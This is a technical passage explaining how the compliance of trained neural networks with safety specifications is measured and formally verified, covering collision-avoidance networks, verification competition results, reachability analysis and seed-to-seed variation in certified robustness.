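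### Compliance without the lowest loss

A network can meet a tolerance without being optimal. In the $|x|$ example, weights of 0.96 and −0.96 give a largest error of 0.04, which is within the tolerance of 0.05 even though the loss is above zero. Stopping training at that point would be sub-optimal, but the network would comply with the specification. If the specification allowed errors of up to 1, even the network in the poor minimum would comply.

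Conversely, a network can reach the global minimum of its training loss and still break the specification, for example because training data is missing. Suppose the training examples for $|x|$ cover only inputs from 0 to 1. Two positive weights that add up to 1 then fit every example perfectly, so the network that was stuck at a spurious minimum is now at a global minimum. Its outputs have not changed, so its error at $x = -1$ is still 1.

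A network can make large errors in narrow gaps between its training examples. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a rapidly oscillating function. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19. They also proved that guaranteeing a small error everywhere can require more samples than anyone could collect. The proof uses a function that is zero except for a narrow spike. If the spike falls between samples, no training method can distinguish the function from zero. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error below 1/1024 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe.

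That theorem requires one method to work for every target such a network could represent. Engineers who know their target is smooth may need far fewer samples. When a collision-avoidance network is trained on every entry of a table, the training data include every state it has to match.

Labels can also contradict the specification. Suppose the output for some input must be within 0.05 of 1, but one label in ten for that input is 0 and the rest are 1. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it is lowest at the average label, 0.9, which breaches the specification. The loss there is 0.045. An output of 1 would comply, but its loss is 0.05, so better training moves the network away from compliance.

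When a network cannot fit every input, minimising the loss can leave large errors on rare inputs. An extreme case is a network that can output only a constant. Suppose the reference value is 0 for 999 inputs in 1,000 and 1 for the remaining input, and the tolerance is 0.5. The loss is lowest, at about 0.0005, when the output is 0.001, but the error on the rare input is then 0.999. Only an output of 0.5 meets the tolerance on every input, and its loss is 0.125, about 250 times the minimum. The same trade-off arises in larger networks, where correcting an error of 1 on one input in a million lowers the loss only about as much as correcting errors of 0.001 on all the others.

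### Specifications that limit a failure rate

The loss is most informative when the specification concerns an average. For example, a network might output a number near 1 for images with a "No Entry" sign and near 0 for the rest, with a cut-off at 0.5. It can miss a sign only if its error is at least 0.5, so the share of misses is at most $2L/0.5^2 = 8L$. In Pai's taxiing example, the network is allowed to miss at most one image in ten. A loss below 0.0125, measured over images that contain a sign, would guarantee this as long as those images represent what the camera captures in service.

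Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that a classifier's failure rate in service equals a measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, the probability of failure on demand. They divide it into three parts:

- **Estimation error:** the gap between the trained network and the best network of the same design.
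- **Approximation error:** the gap between that network and the best possible classifier.
- **Bayes error:** the share of wrong answers that even the best possible classifier would give, for instance because people label the same image differently.

Better training can reduce only the estimation error. If the other two parts of the error already exceed the permitted failure rate, no setting of the weights meets the specification. If they are well below it, a network can comply even when its training is somewhat sub-optimal. The "best network" here is the one with the fewest wrong answers, which need not be the one with the lowest training loss.

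### Specifications on the chosen advisory

For a collision-avoidance network, the size of a score error matters less than whether the error changes which advisory ranks first. Let $m(x)$ be the gap between the table's best and second-best scores at $x$. If every score the network gives at $x$ is wrong by less than $m(x)/2$, the same advisory must still rank first.

Large errors are harmless where the gap between the two best scores is wide. Adding 10 to all five scores in every state would produce a loss of 50 without changing any advisory. But when the gap is narrow, as with scores of 10.0 and 9.9, an error of just 0.06 in each, in opposite directions, can reverse their order. The squared error is therefore neither sound nor complete for this kind of specification.

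The problem is worse between grid points, because the gap between the scores of two advisories shrinks to zero wherever the required advisory changes. Almost any error there shifts the boundary slightly, so exact agreement over a continuous region is hardly achievable. In a finite table without ties, there is a smallest gap, and training could in principle keep the errors small enough to preserve every advisory.

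Julian and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network with ordinary squared error. It approximated the scores accurately but kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. They then penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another one, and the network kept 90–94% of the turn advisories. They still trained it on the scores, rather than on the advisories alone, because the system averages the scores over several possible positions of the intruder when sensor readings are uncertain.

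Christensen and colleagues discarded the scores and trained their networks only to pick the right advisory. Among smaller networks for vertical collision avoidance, this cut the median share of wrong advisories by at least a factor of ten. They mention an earlier study in which training on scores worked better, but that study tested the alternative on only one network, which was much wider. The loss determines which network is the global minimum, so even with perfect training, rates of compliance can differ greatly from one loss to another.

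### Loss and breaches measured together

Julian and colleagues measured the score error and the share of wrong advisories for several compressed versions of the table. When they removed 60% of their full network's connections in small steps, retraining after each, the score error doubled from 0.923 and the share of wrong advisories doubled from 2.02%. Decision trees, which split the table by yes-or-no questions, had an error above 3.0 and more than 6% wrong advisories when limited to 100 MB. In these comparisons, breaches rose roughly in proportion to the score error. The gain from penalising errors unevenly shows that this relationship need not hold when the loss function changes.

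Christensen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training, because they trained their networks on the complete tables, which rules out missing data as a cause of the remaining breaches. They also kept the best of five training runs for each network. The final networks gave the required advisory in 99.65% of states for horizontal avoidance and 97.77% for vertical avoidance, but that still leaves about 7,500 wrong advisories in the horizontal table and 810,000 in the vertical table.

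Some of those errors may come from networks that are too small, but training also seems to play a part, because the median share of wrong advisories rose as depth increased beyond five hidden layers. A ReLU network can use an extra layer of the same width to pass values on unchanged, so adding layers cannot raise the lowest reachable loss. The extra breaches therefore point to sub-optimal training, and Christensen and colleagues also suspect that deeper networks are harder to optimise.

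Neural networks used for electricity grids can be accurate on average and still seriously breach their specification. These networks predict economical settings for generators, which must respect physical limits on power, voltage and current. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), the average error in predicted generation was below 1% of the generators' limits, but an exact search over all permitted inputs found that the worst violations could be substantial. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) tested networks on 5,000 samples for each of four grids with 57 to 793 connection points. Average violations were minor, but the upper bounds on violations that a verifier proved were larger than the worst violations in the samples. Because the verifier had limited time, part of this difference may come from loose bounds, so violations as large as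 the bounds may not actually occur.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) reports that 36 of the 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks broke at least one safety property after ordinary training, yet no violation that conflicted with accuracy appeared at any test point. The count probably overstates the danger, because it includes violations involving distant, slow intruders, and the developers later accepted that behaviour.

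Some breaches persist no matter how the network is trained. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) compares controllers produced by ordinary training, training on deliberately difficult inputs, and training with a property built into the loss. The two newer methods kept the drone closer to its target path under one property and made no difference under another. Every network tested violated a third property, so an unlucky minimum is unlikely to be the cause.

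## How is compliance checked once training has ended?

Once training has ended, the weights are fixed, and engineers need evidence that the network meets its specification. Checking this does not depend on how training produced the weights. Any retraining changes the weights, so the check has to be repeated.

### How many tests are enough?

The simplest check is to run the network on many inputs and look for wrong answers. If the network fails with probability $p$ on inputs drawn as they occur in service, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, engineers need this probability to be at most 5%:

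$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

In Pai's taxiing example, 29 images without a miss would show that the network misses fewer than one sign in ten. The limit for the whole warning function, $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, requires about 15,000 operations without a failure. A limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour requires three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of flying. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. If even one failure occurs during testing, engineers need still more tests.

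A property must hold for every input in a region, so a low failure rate is not enough to show compliance. If a fault never appeared in the 1.5 million simulated encounters of the earlier collision-avoidance campaign, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that it arises in fewer than two encounters in a million, but not that it never arises. Tests drawn uniformly at random from the region can also miss counterexamples. If the counterexamples fill a box that spans 1% of the range of each of the five inputs, they occupy $10^{-10}$ of the region, and 30 billion such tests would still have a 5% chance of missing the box.

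Tests can prove a property only if engineers also know how much the output can change between them. Take a network with one input and two units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1$$

The specification requires the output to stay at or below 0.6. Neither unit's output changes faster than $x$ itself, so $f$ has a slope of at most 2. Ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, put every input within 0.05 of a tested one. The highest output in these tests is 0.5, so no output can exceed $0.5 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.6$, and the network complies. With five inputs, the same spacing would take 100,000 tests. In a deep network, simple limits on each layer's slope multiply, so the tests would have to be much closer together.

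### Splitting the network into cases

Formal verification analyses the network's weights instead of sampled outputs. A verifier usually negates the property and searches for a counterexample, which here is an $x$ between 0 and 1 with $f(x) > 0.6$. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds.

The first unit of the small network is on throughout the range, so it always outputs $x$. The second unit can be off or on:

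- **Off** ($x \le 0.5$): the output is $x$, which is at most 0.5.
- **On** ($x \ge 0.5$): the output is $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$.

The largest output is therefore exactly 0.5, and no counterexample exists.

In a larger network, fixing every unit as on or off leaves a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can decide whether they have a solution. But each combination of on and off units is a separate case, and a prototype collision-avoidance network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

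Their verifier, Reluplex, delays splitting units into separate on and off cases for as long as it can. It gives each unit two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the output, and at first lets them violate the ReLU rule. The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear conditions. Reluplex then picks a unit whose variables break the ReLU rule, corrects one of them, and repeats the process. It splits a unit only after correcting it five times. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the limits on every variable, and a unit whose sum can no longer be negative must be on. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the others.

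This made a large practical difference. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, each with a four-hour limit, and the slowest took 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general-purpose logic solvers solved more than two.

### Bounding the output layer by layer

Most leading verifiers first calculate limits on the output and split only where those limits are too loose. The crudest limits are intervals. In the small network, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1. The upper limit of 1 is too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.6, because the calculation combines the first unit's highest value with the second's lowest, although no single $x$ produces both.

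Linear bounds retain some of the connection between units. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give the standard form for a unit whose weighted sum $h$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$:

$$\alpha h \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The lower line is valid for any $\alpha$ in the range, so a verifier can choose the value that gives the tightest bound. In the small network, $h = x - 0.5$, so $f(x) \le x - \alpha(x - 0.5)$. With $\alpha = 0$ the upper limit is still 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it falls to 0.75, and with $\alpha = 1$ to 0.5, which proves the property without splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values of $\alpha$ by following the gradient, much as training does for weights.

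In a deep network even the best lines usually leave some slack, so the verifier uses branch and bound. It divides the problem, bounds each part, discards the parts it has proved and divides the rest again. It can divide either the range of inputs or the states of the units. Suppose a verifier uses only intervals and cuts the small network's range at 0.5. The lower half gives a limit of 0.5, but the upper half still gives 1, so the verifier has to cut the upper half into five pieces of width 0.1, each with a limit of 0.6. If it uses the exact linear form in each half instead, the single cut at 0.5 is enough. Dividing the inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks. For images with thousands of pixels, the verifier usually needs to divide the unit states instead.

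### Proved, broken or undecided

A verifier reports a property as proved if it establishes that no input in the region breaks it, broken if it finds a counterexample, and undecided if its bounds are too loose or time runs out. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition, a complete verifier never leaves a property undecided and never reports a violation that does not exist. In practice, even complete methods run into time limits. Incomplete methods gain speed by leaving some properties undecided.

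An undecided property counts as not shown, because compliance requires evidence and an undecided verdict provides none. For the small network, plain intervals leave both $f(x) \le 0.6$ and $f(x) \le 0.4$ undecided, even though the network meets the first requirement and breaks the second, for example at $x = 0.5$.

### The ten collision-avoidance properties

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the 45 prototype networks have become a standard test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report new results for all ten in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Properties 1 to 4 apply to many networks, and the other six apply to one network each. In these networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

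| Property | Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 networks, undecided on 4 | Proved on all 45 |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Broken on 35 of 36 | Broken on 39 of 45 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 | Broken on 3 of 45 |
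| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, slower and flying away: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on all 42 | Broken on 3 of 45 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | Proved | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Undecided | Broken |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Broken | Broken |
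| 9 | Nearby intruder after a weak right turn: strong left turn | Proved | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | Proved | Proved |

Ladner and colleagues number the 186 checks but don't say which property each one tests, so the last column assumes that the list is ordered by property. The totals fit this order, and so do the 2017 verdicts, with one exception for property 2. Reluplex reported that 35 of the 36 networks after the first nine break this property, but in 2026 five verifiers proved that two of those 36 satisfy it, leaving only 34 that break it. If the assumed order is right, the three networks that break properties 3 and 4 are the seventh, eighth and ninth in the list.

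Of the 186 checks, 47 found a violation, but most of these are weak evidence about safety. Property 2 accounts for 39, all of a kind the developers had already accepted. Another six come from properties 3 and 4, which Katz and colleagues wrote for only 42 networks. Reluplex proved both properties on all 42, so the three networks that fail must be the ones the original specification left out. The other two are violations of properties 7 and 8, each on a single network.

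The four networks whose compliance with property 1 was undecided in 2017 do comply, but the network left undecided for property 7 does not. Treating "no counterexample found" as a pass would therefore have been wrong for property 7.

Verification has also become much faster. Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove property 6 on the one network it applies to. In 2026, the verifier Vibecheck took 8.4 seconds, though it ran on newer hardware with a graphics processor.

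### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The annual competition runs all the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost and stops each check at a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an undecided one earns nothing and a wrong one loses 150. In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 25 groups of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

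The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 3,373 checks in its main track. α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 checks (94%). It proved 1,982 properties and showed that 1,182 were violated. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 checks decided. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits, decided 46%. Deciding many of the remaining checks therefore depends on splitting.

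The winner's results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Weights | Inputs | Checks | Time limit per check | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | about 6 minutes on average | 100% |
| Small images, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
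| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 8 minutes | 80% |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every check on the network with 138 million weights, where some of the properties allow only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the checks undecided for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but combine their inputs in ways that are harder to bound. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 of its decisions were counterexamples, and no verifier proved any of the properties.

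These shares do not describe typical inputs, because the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones. A larger survey in the 2026 report covers 60,000 unselected checks on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided.

The networks for aircraft parts, which come from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, use recent sensor readings to estimate how long a component such as a bearing will last. The engineers specified three types of property. Small changes in a few readings must not alter the estimate much, a steady shift in a reading must move the estimate in the expected direction, and inputs within certain ranges must give estimates within a certain range. Seven verifiers decided all 62 checks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Collins varied the size of the changes from 5% to 40% to obtain problems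 of different difficulty, so the 17 failures do not necessarily mean that the networks are unfit for use. The results do show that verifiers can give definite answers about an industrial network of this size within minutes.

### Checking the whole controlled system

The checks so far each concern a single output of the network, but a requirement on the whole controlled system concerns a sequence of outputs. Reachability analysis checks such a requirement by starting with the set of all permitted initial states. It bounds the network's outputs over that set and uses the equations of motion to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

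The main difficulty is that the sets can grow much larger than the true range of states. Suppose a controller uses the small network from above to bring a quantity $s$ to zero:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - f(s_t), \qquad 0 \le s_1 \le 1$$

The network outputs $s$ when $s is at most 0.5 and outputs 0.5 otherwise, so every starting value reaches zero within two steps. An analysis that keeps only a lower and an upper limit subtracts an output between 0 and 0.5 from a state between 0 and 1, which gives a next state between −0.5 and 1. After the second step the range is −1 to 1. If −1 were unsafe, the analysis could not prove safety, although the system never goes below zero.

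The cause, as with the interval bounds earlier, is that the calculation discards the fact that a low state gives a low output. Reachability tools therefore use shapes that record such dependencies. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are boxes stretched and skewed by linear maps. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which can represent the outputs of a ReLU network exactly, though this may require a very large number of sets.

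Collision avoidance is also harder to analyze because advisories change abruptly. When a set of states crosses the boundary between two advisories, the analysis has to follow both. With five advisories, ten steps could produce nearly ten million branches in the worst case. Finding a violation can be much easier, since one simulated near collision is enough. Bak and Tran found counterexamples of this kind, which tighter bounds could not overturn.

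Following the sets step by step covers only a limited time. To cover all future time, engineers can look for a set of states $S$ that contains every initial state and no unsafe one, and that the system can never leave:

$$F(s, f(s)) \in S \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

This condition concerns only one step, so an ordinary verifier can check it. In one group of problems in the 2026 competition, a second network describes $S$ and is merged with the controller and the equations of motion into one large network. The systems have two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN showed that the condition holds in six of the 12 checks and fails in the other six.

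A related group of 80 properties concerns whether a controller will bring a small drone back to steady flight. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of them and found counterexamples for the other 12, while no other verifier proved any. However, a neural network approximates the drone's motion in place of the equations of motion. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation, and engineers would have to show separately how closely it matches the real drone.

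### Images without a formal specification

For perception tasks, verifiers mostly check robustness around individual images. If $x$ is an image with the correct label $y$, the property is

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A classifier is robust on an image if the correct label keeps the highest score when every pixel value changes by at most $\varepsilon$. One classifier in the 2026 report labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and 66.0% were also proved robust to changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. Another 6.6% of the checks remained undecided, so the proved share could reach at most 72.6% with unlimited computing time.

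Such a proof covers only small changes to images that engineers already have, not the next image from the camera or changes such as fog and glare that alter many pixels strongly. Some researchers attach an image generator to the front of the network. In one such problem, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, which the generator produces from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and the leading verifiers decided all 60 checks on it. As with a simulator, the proofs cover only the generated images.

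### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Verifiers are usually designed for exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Rounding affects both the deployed network and the verifier's calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error exceeded $10^{-6}$, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

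Rounding matters most when an output is very close to the limit. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one verifier could prove a property, another could report a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample refutes another verifier's proof only if its input lies exactly in the specified region and the network gives a forbidden output when run in a fixed software environment. This result holds only for that environment, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. Engineers can guard against rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than they need. The small network's true maximum of 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.1, far more than any rounding error.

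Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. α,β-CROWN's failure was on a group of problems designed to expose faulty verifiers. Some of these problems have counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find.

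False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no direct check on a proof. Unless the right answer is known in advance, the competition detects a false proof only when another verifier finds a valid counterexample. The verifier Act reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of them. The proposers had already removed the images for which a standard search finds a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Act also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, so its extra 77 proofs are weak evidence for compliance.

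One remedy is to repeat the check with a second, independently written verifier. A stronger remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check step by step. Several research groups are working on this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal for the competition.

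## Do equally accurate networks comply equally well?

Networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can differ widely in how many properties a verifier can prove, even if only their random seeds differ. Measuring accuracy therefore cannot replace checking a network against the specification. Because of this variation, a simple remedy may be to train many networks and keep one that passes the check, but whether this works depends on how strong the check is.

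### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

The most direct evidence comes from Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. All the networks had the same four-layer design. They stopped training each network once its accuracy on the test images reached 99.4% for digits or 84% for frost.

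Le and Cao ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The verifier searched for a proof that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel would alter the network's answer. The network's certified robustness is the share of images for which the verifier found a proof.

The digit networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, or about six images in 10,000. For the frost networks it was 0.198 points. Certified robustness varied far more:

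| Images | Largest change $\varepsilon$ | Mean certified robustness | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
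| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The last column gives the correlation, across networks, between the number of proofs on the first 50 images and the number on the other 50. A high correlation means that networks with more proofs on one half also tended to have more on the other.

### How much of the spread is real?

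A sample of 100 images is small. Suppose the seed had no effect on a network's overall robustness, and only chance decided which images received a proof. If $p$ is the average share of images with a proof, the results would still vary between networks, with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is 5 points when $p = 0.5$. Five of the six frost figures lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, so chance could explain most of that variation. It cannot explain the 20 to 29 points for the digit networks.

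The correlations fit this reading. The best digit networks did well on both halves, so their advantage was real. For frost, the correlations were mostly weak, and Le and Cao conclude that a "lucky" seed may not keep its advantage on new images. However, the correlations are imprecise because there were only ten networks. For the correlation of 0.311, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

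The digit networks may also be more alike than they appear from the spread of 28.9 points. Between $\varepsilon = 0.006$ and $\varepsilon = 0.008$, mean certified robustness falls by about 30 points for every 0.001. The spread therefore means that the networks differ by roughly 0.001 in the change they tolerate, or about a seventh of 0.007. Le and Cao deliberately chose values of $\varepsilon$ over which the mean falls from high to low, where such differences are most visible. The differences still matter for compliance, because a specification sets one value of $\varepsilon$ and a network that tolerates slightly less will violate it.

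Le and Cao count proofs but do not report how many of the other checks found a counterexample and how many ran out of time. Some low-scoring networks may be robust but hard to verify. They would still count as non-compliant, but a longer time limit might narrow the gap between networks. Le and Cao stopped every run at the same accuracy, so the small spread in accuracy is a result of the design, and some networks may have received more training than others. They call their work preliminary, since it covers ten seeds per data set and a single architecture.

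### Why accuracy misses the difference

Accuracy depends only on whether each test input falls on the correct side of the boundary between two answers, while robustness depends on how far the input is from that boundary. Suppose a classifier must distinguish the inputs −1 and 1 and tolerate changes of up to 0.5. Cut-offs at 0 and at 0.8 both give perfect accuracy, but only the cut-off at 0 meets the tolerance requirement. With the cut-off at 0.8, a change of just over 0.2 can alter the answer for the input 1.

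In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) compare networks by the gap between their scores for two classes, rather than by the class they predict. This gap revealed differences between training runs that accuracy alone did not.

Earlier research on seeds mostly studied their effect on accuracy. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained 500 networks on the small images of CIFAR-10 and found that accuracies of about 90.5% were as common as accuracies of about 91.0%. Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2023) showed that such gaps are mostly noise from the limited number of test images, rather than differences in quality.

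Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths and split the test images into two halves of 5,000. After the longest training, the best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. The networks' errors on different images were almost independent. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, independent errors imply that accuracy on $n$ images has a variance of

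$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, which puts the standard deviation of true accuracy at about 0.03 points.

These results are compatible with the large spread among the digit networks, because two networks can be equally accurate on images like those they trained on and still behave differently on other inputs. Jordan also found real differences between seeds when training was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data.

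D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. Across the copies, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them, where mean accuracy was 19.7%. With 50,000 photographs, chance would account for less than 0.2 of those 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

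They found a similar problem in ten networks that detected eye disease. The networks' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test images.

### Did the weaker networks reach worse minima?

Le and Cao's results do not answer this question. They matched the networks on accuracy but did not report the final training loss, which can differ between equally accurate networks. They also stopped training at a target accuracy, so the networks may not have reached a minimum of the loss.

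Equal losses would not guarantee equal compliance either. When the earlier two-unit network learns $|x|$ from positive inputs only, some global minima of its training loss comply and others do not. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. There is no reason to expect such a procedure to favor the compliant ones.

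The variation may be much smaller when the training loss includes the property. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports ten seeds for each of four combinations of network and data set, using a method that trains for provable robustness. The standard deviation of certified robustness was between 0.56 and 2.45 points. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports five runs for each of ten network designs, with standard deviations of at most 0.9 points. The comparison with Le and Cao's results is only rough because these experiments used different networks and ways of computing proofs.

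It does weaken one of Le and Cao's conclusions. They surveyed 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of up to 9.85 points, and argue that these gains are unconvincing because results can vary more than that between seeds. But they measured this variation on ordinarily trained networks, while much of this research uses training methods designed to produce provable robustness. The 9.85-point improvement comes from the 2019 paper, in which repeated runs varied by less than a point.

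However, special training is not always stable. The same 2019 paper reports that a simpler method that uses only interval bounds can give very different results from different starting weights. Those bounds are very loose at the start of training, and many runs then converge to a poor solution.

### Train many and keep the one that passes

If compliance varies from run to run, engineers can train several networks and check each of them. Suppose each run independently produces a compliant network with probability $q$. The chance that at least one of $k$ runs complies is

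$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.3$, the chance that at least one of ten runs produces a compliant network is 97%. A system made of many networks needs more runs per network. The collision-avoidance prototype has 45 networks, and all of them have to comply. With ten runs each, the chance of finding a compliant version of every network is only 28%. With 20 runs each, it rises to 96%.

Le and Cao object to choosing the best seed. They argue that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after the results are known, and that a large gain from changing the seed gives little reason to think the network has learned the task. The objection is sound if engineers use results on 100 images to predict behaviour on new ones. It does not apply to a complete proof that a property holds for every input in a region, because the proof concerns the final weights and is valid however many earlier networks failed.

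Testing every possible case also prevents luck in the choice of test cases from affecting the result. Christensen and colleagues kept the best of five training runs, but they scored each network on the entire collision-avoidance table.

#### How often does a run comply?

In practice, $q$ can be far below 0.3. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to steer a wheeled robot to a target. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximize reward. They kept 780 networks that had reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts, and checked each against six properties. Three forbid driving into an obstacle when the robot could turn away instead, and three forbid turning on the spot forever.

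Only two of the 780 networks passed. The training algorithm made a large difference. Of the 260 networks trained with each algorithm, 24 satisfied all three collision properties with PPO, four with Reinforce and none with DDQN.

If 2 in 780 were the true probability of success, engineers would need about 1,170 runs for a 95% chance of finding one compliant network. That estimate is uncertain because the runs were not independent. Amir and colleagues trained each algorithm with 52 seeds and saved five versions of each network at different stages of training. In 32 cases, a network satisfied one of the turning properties and then violated it after further training, so an earlier version may comply when the final one does not.

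The proofs also apply only to the six properties. One of the two successful networks would drive forward only if the nearest obstacle ahead was at least twice as far away as the other network required. Requiring that much distance can stop a robot from reaching a target close to an obstacle.

#### When the check is only a sample

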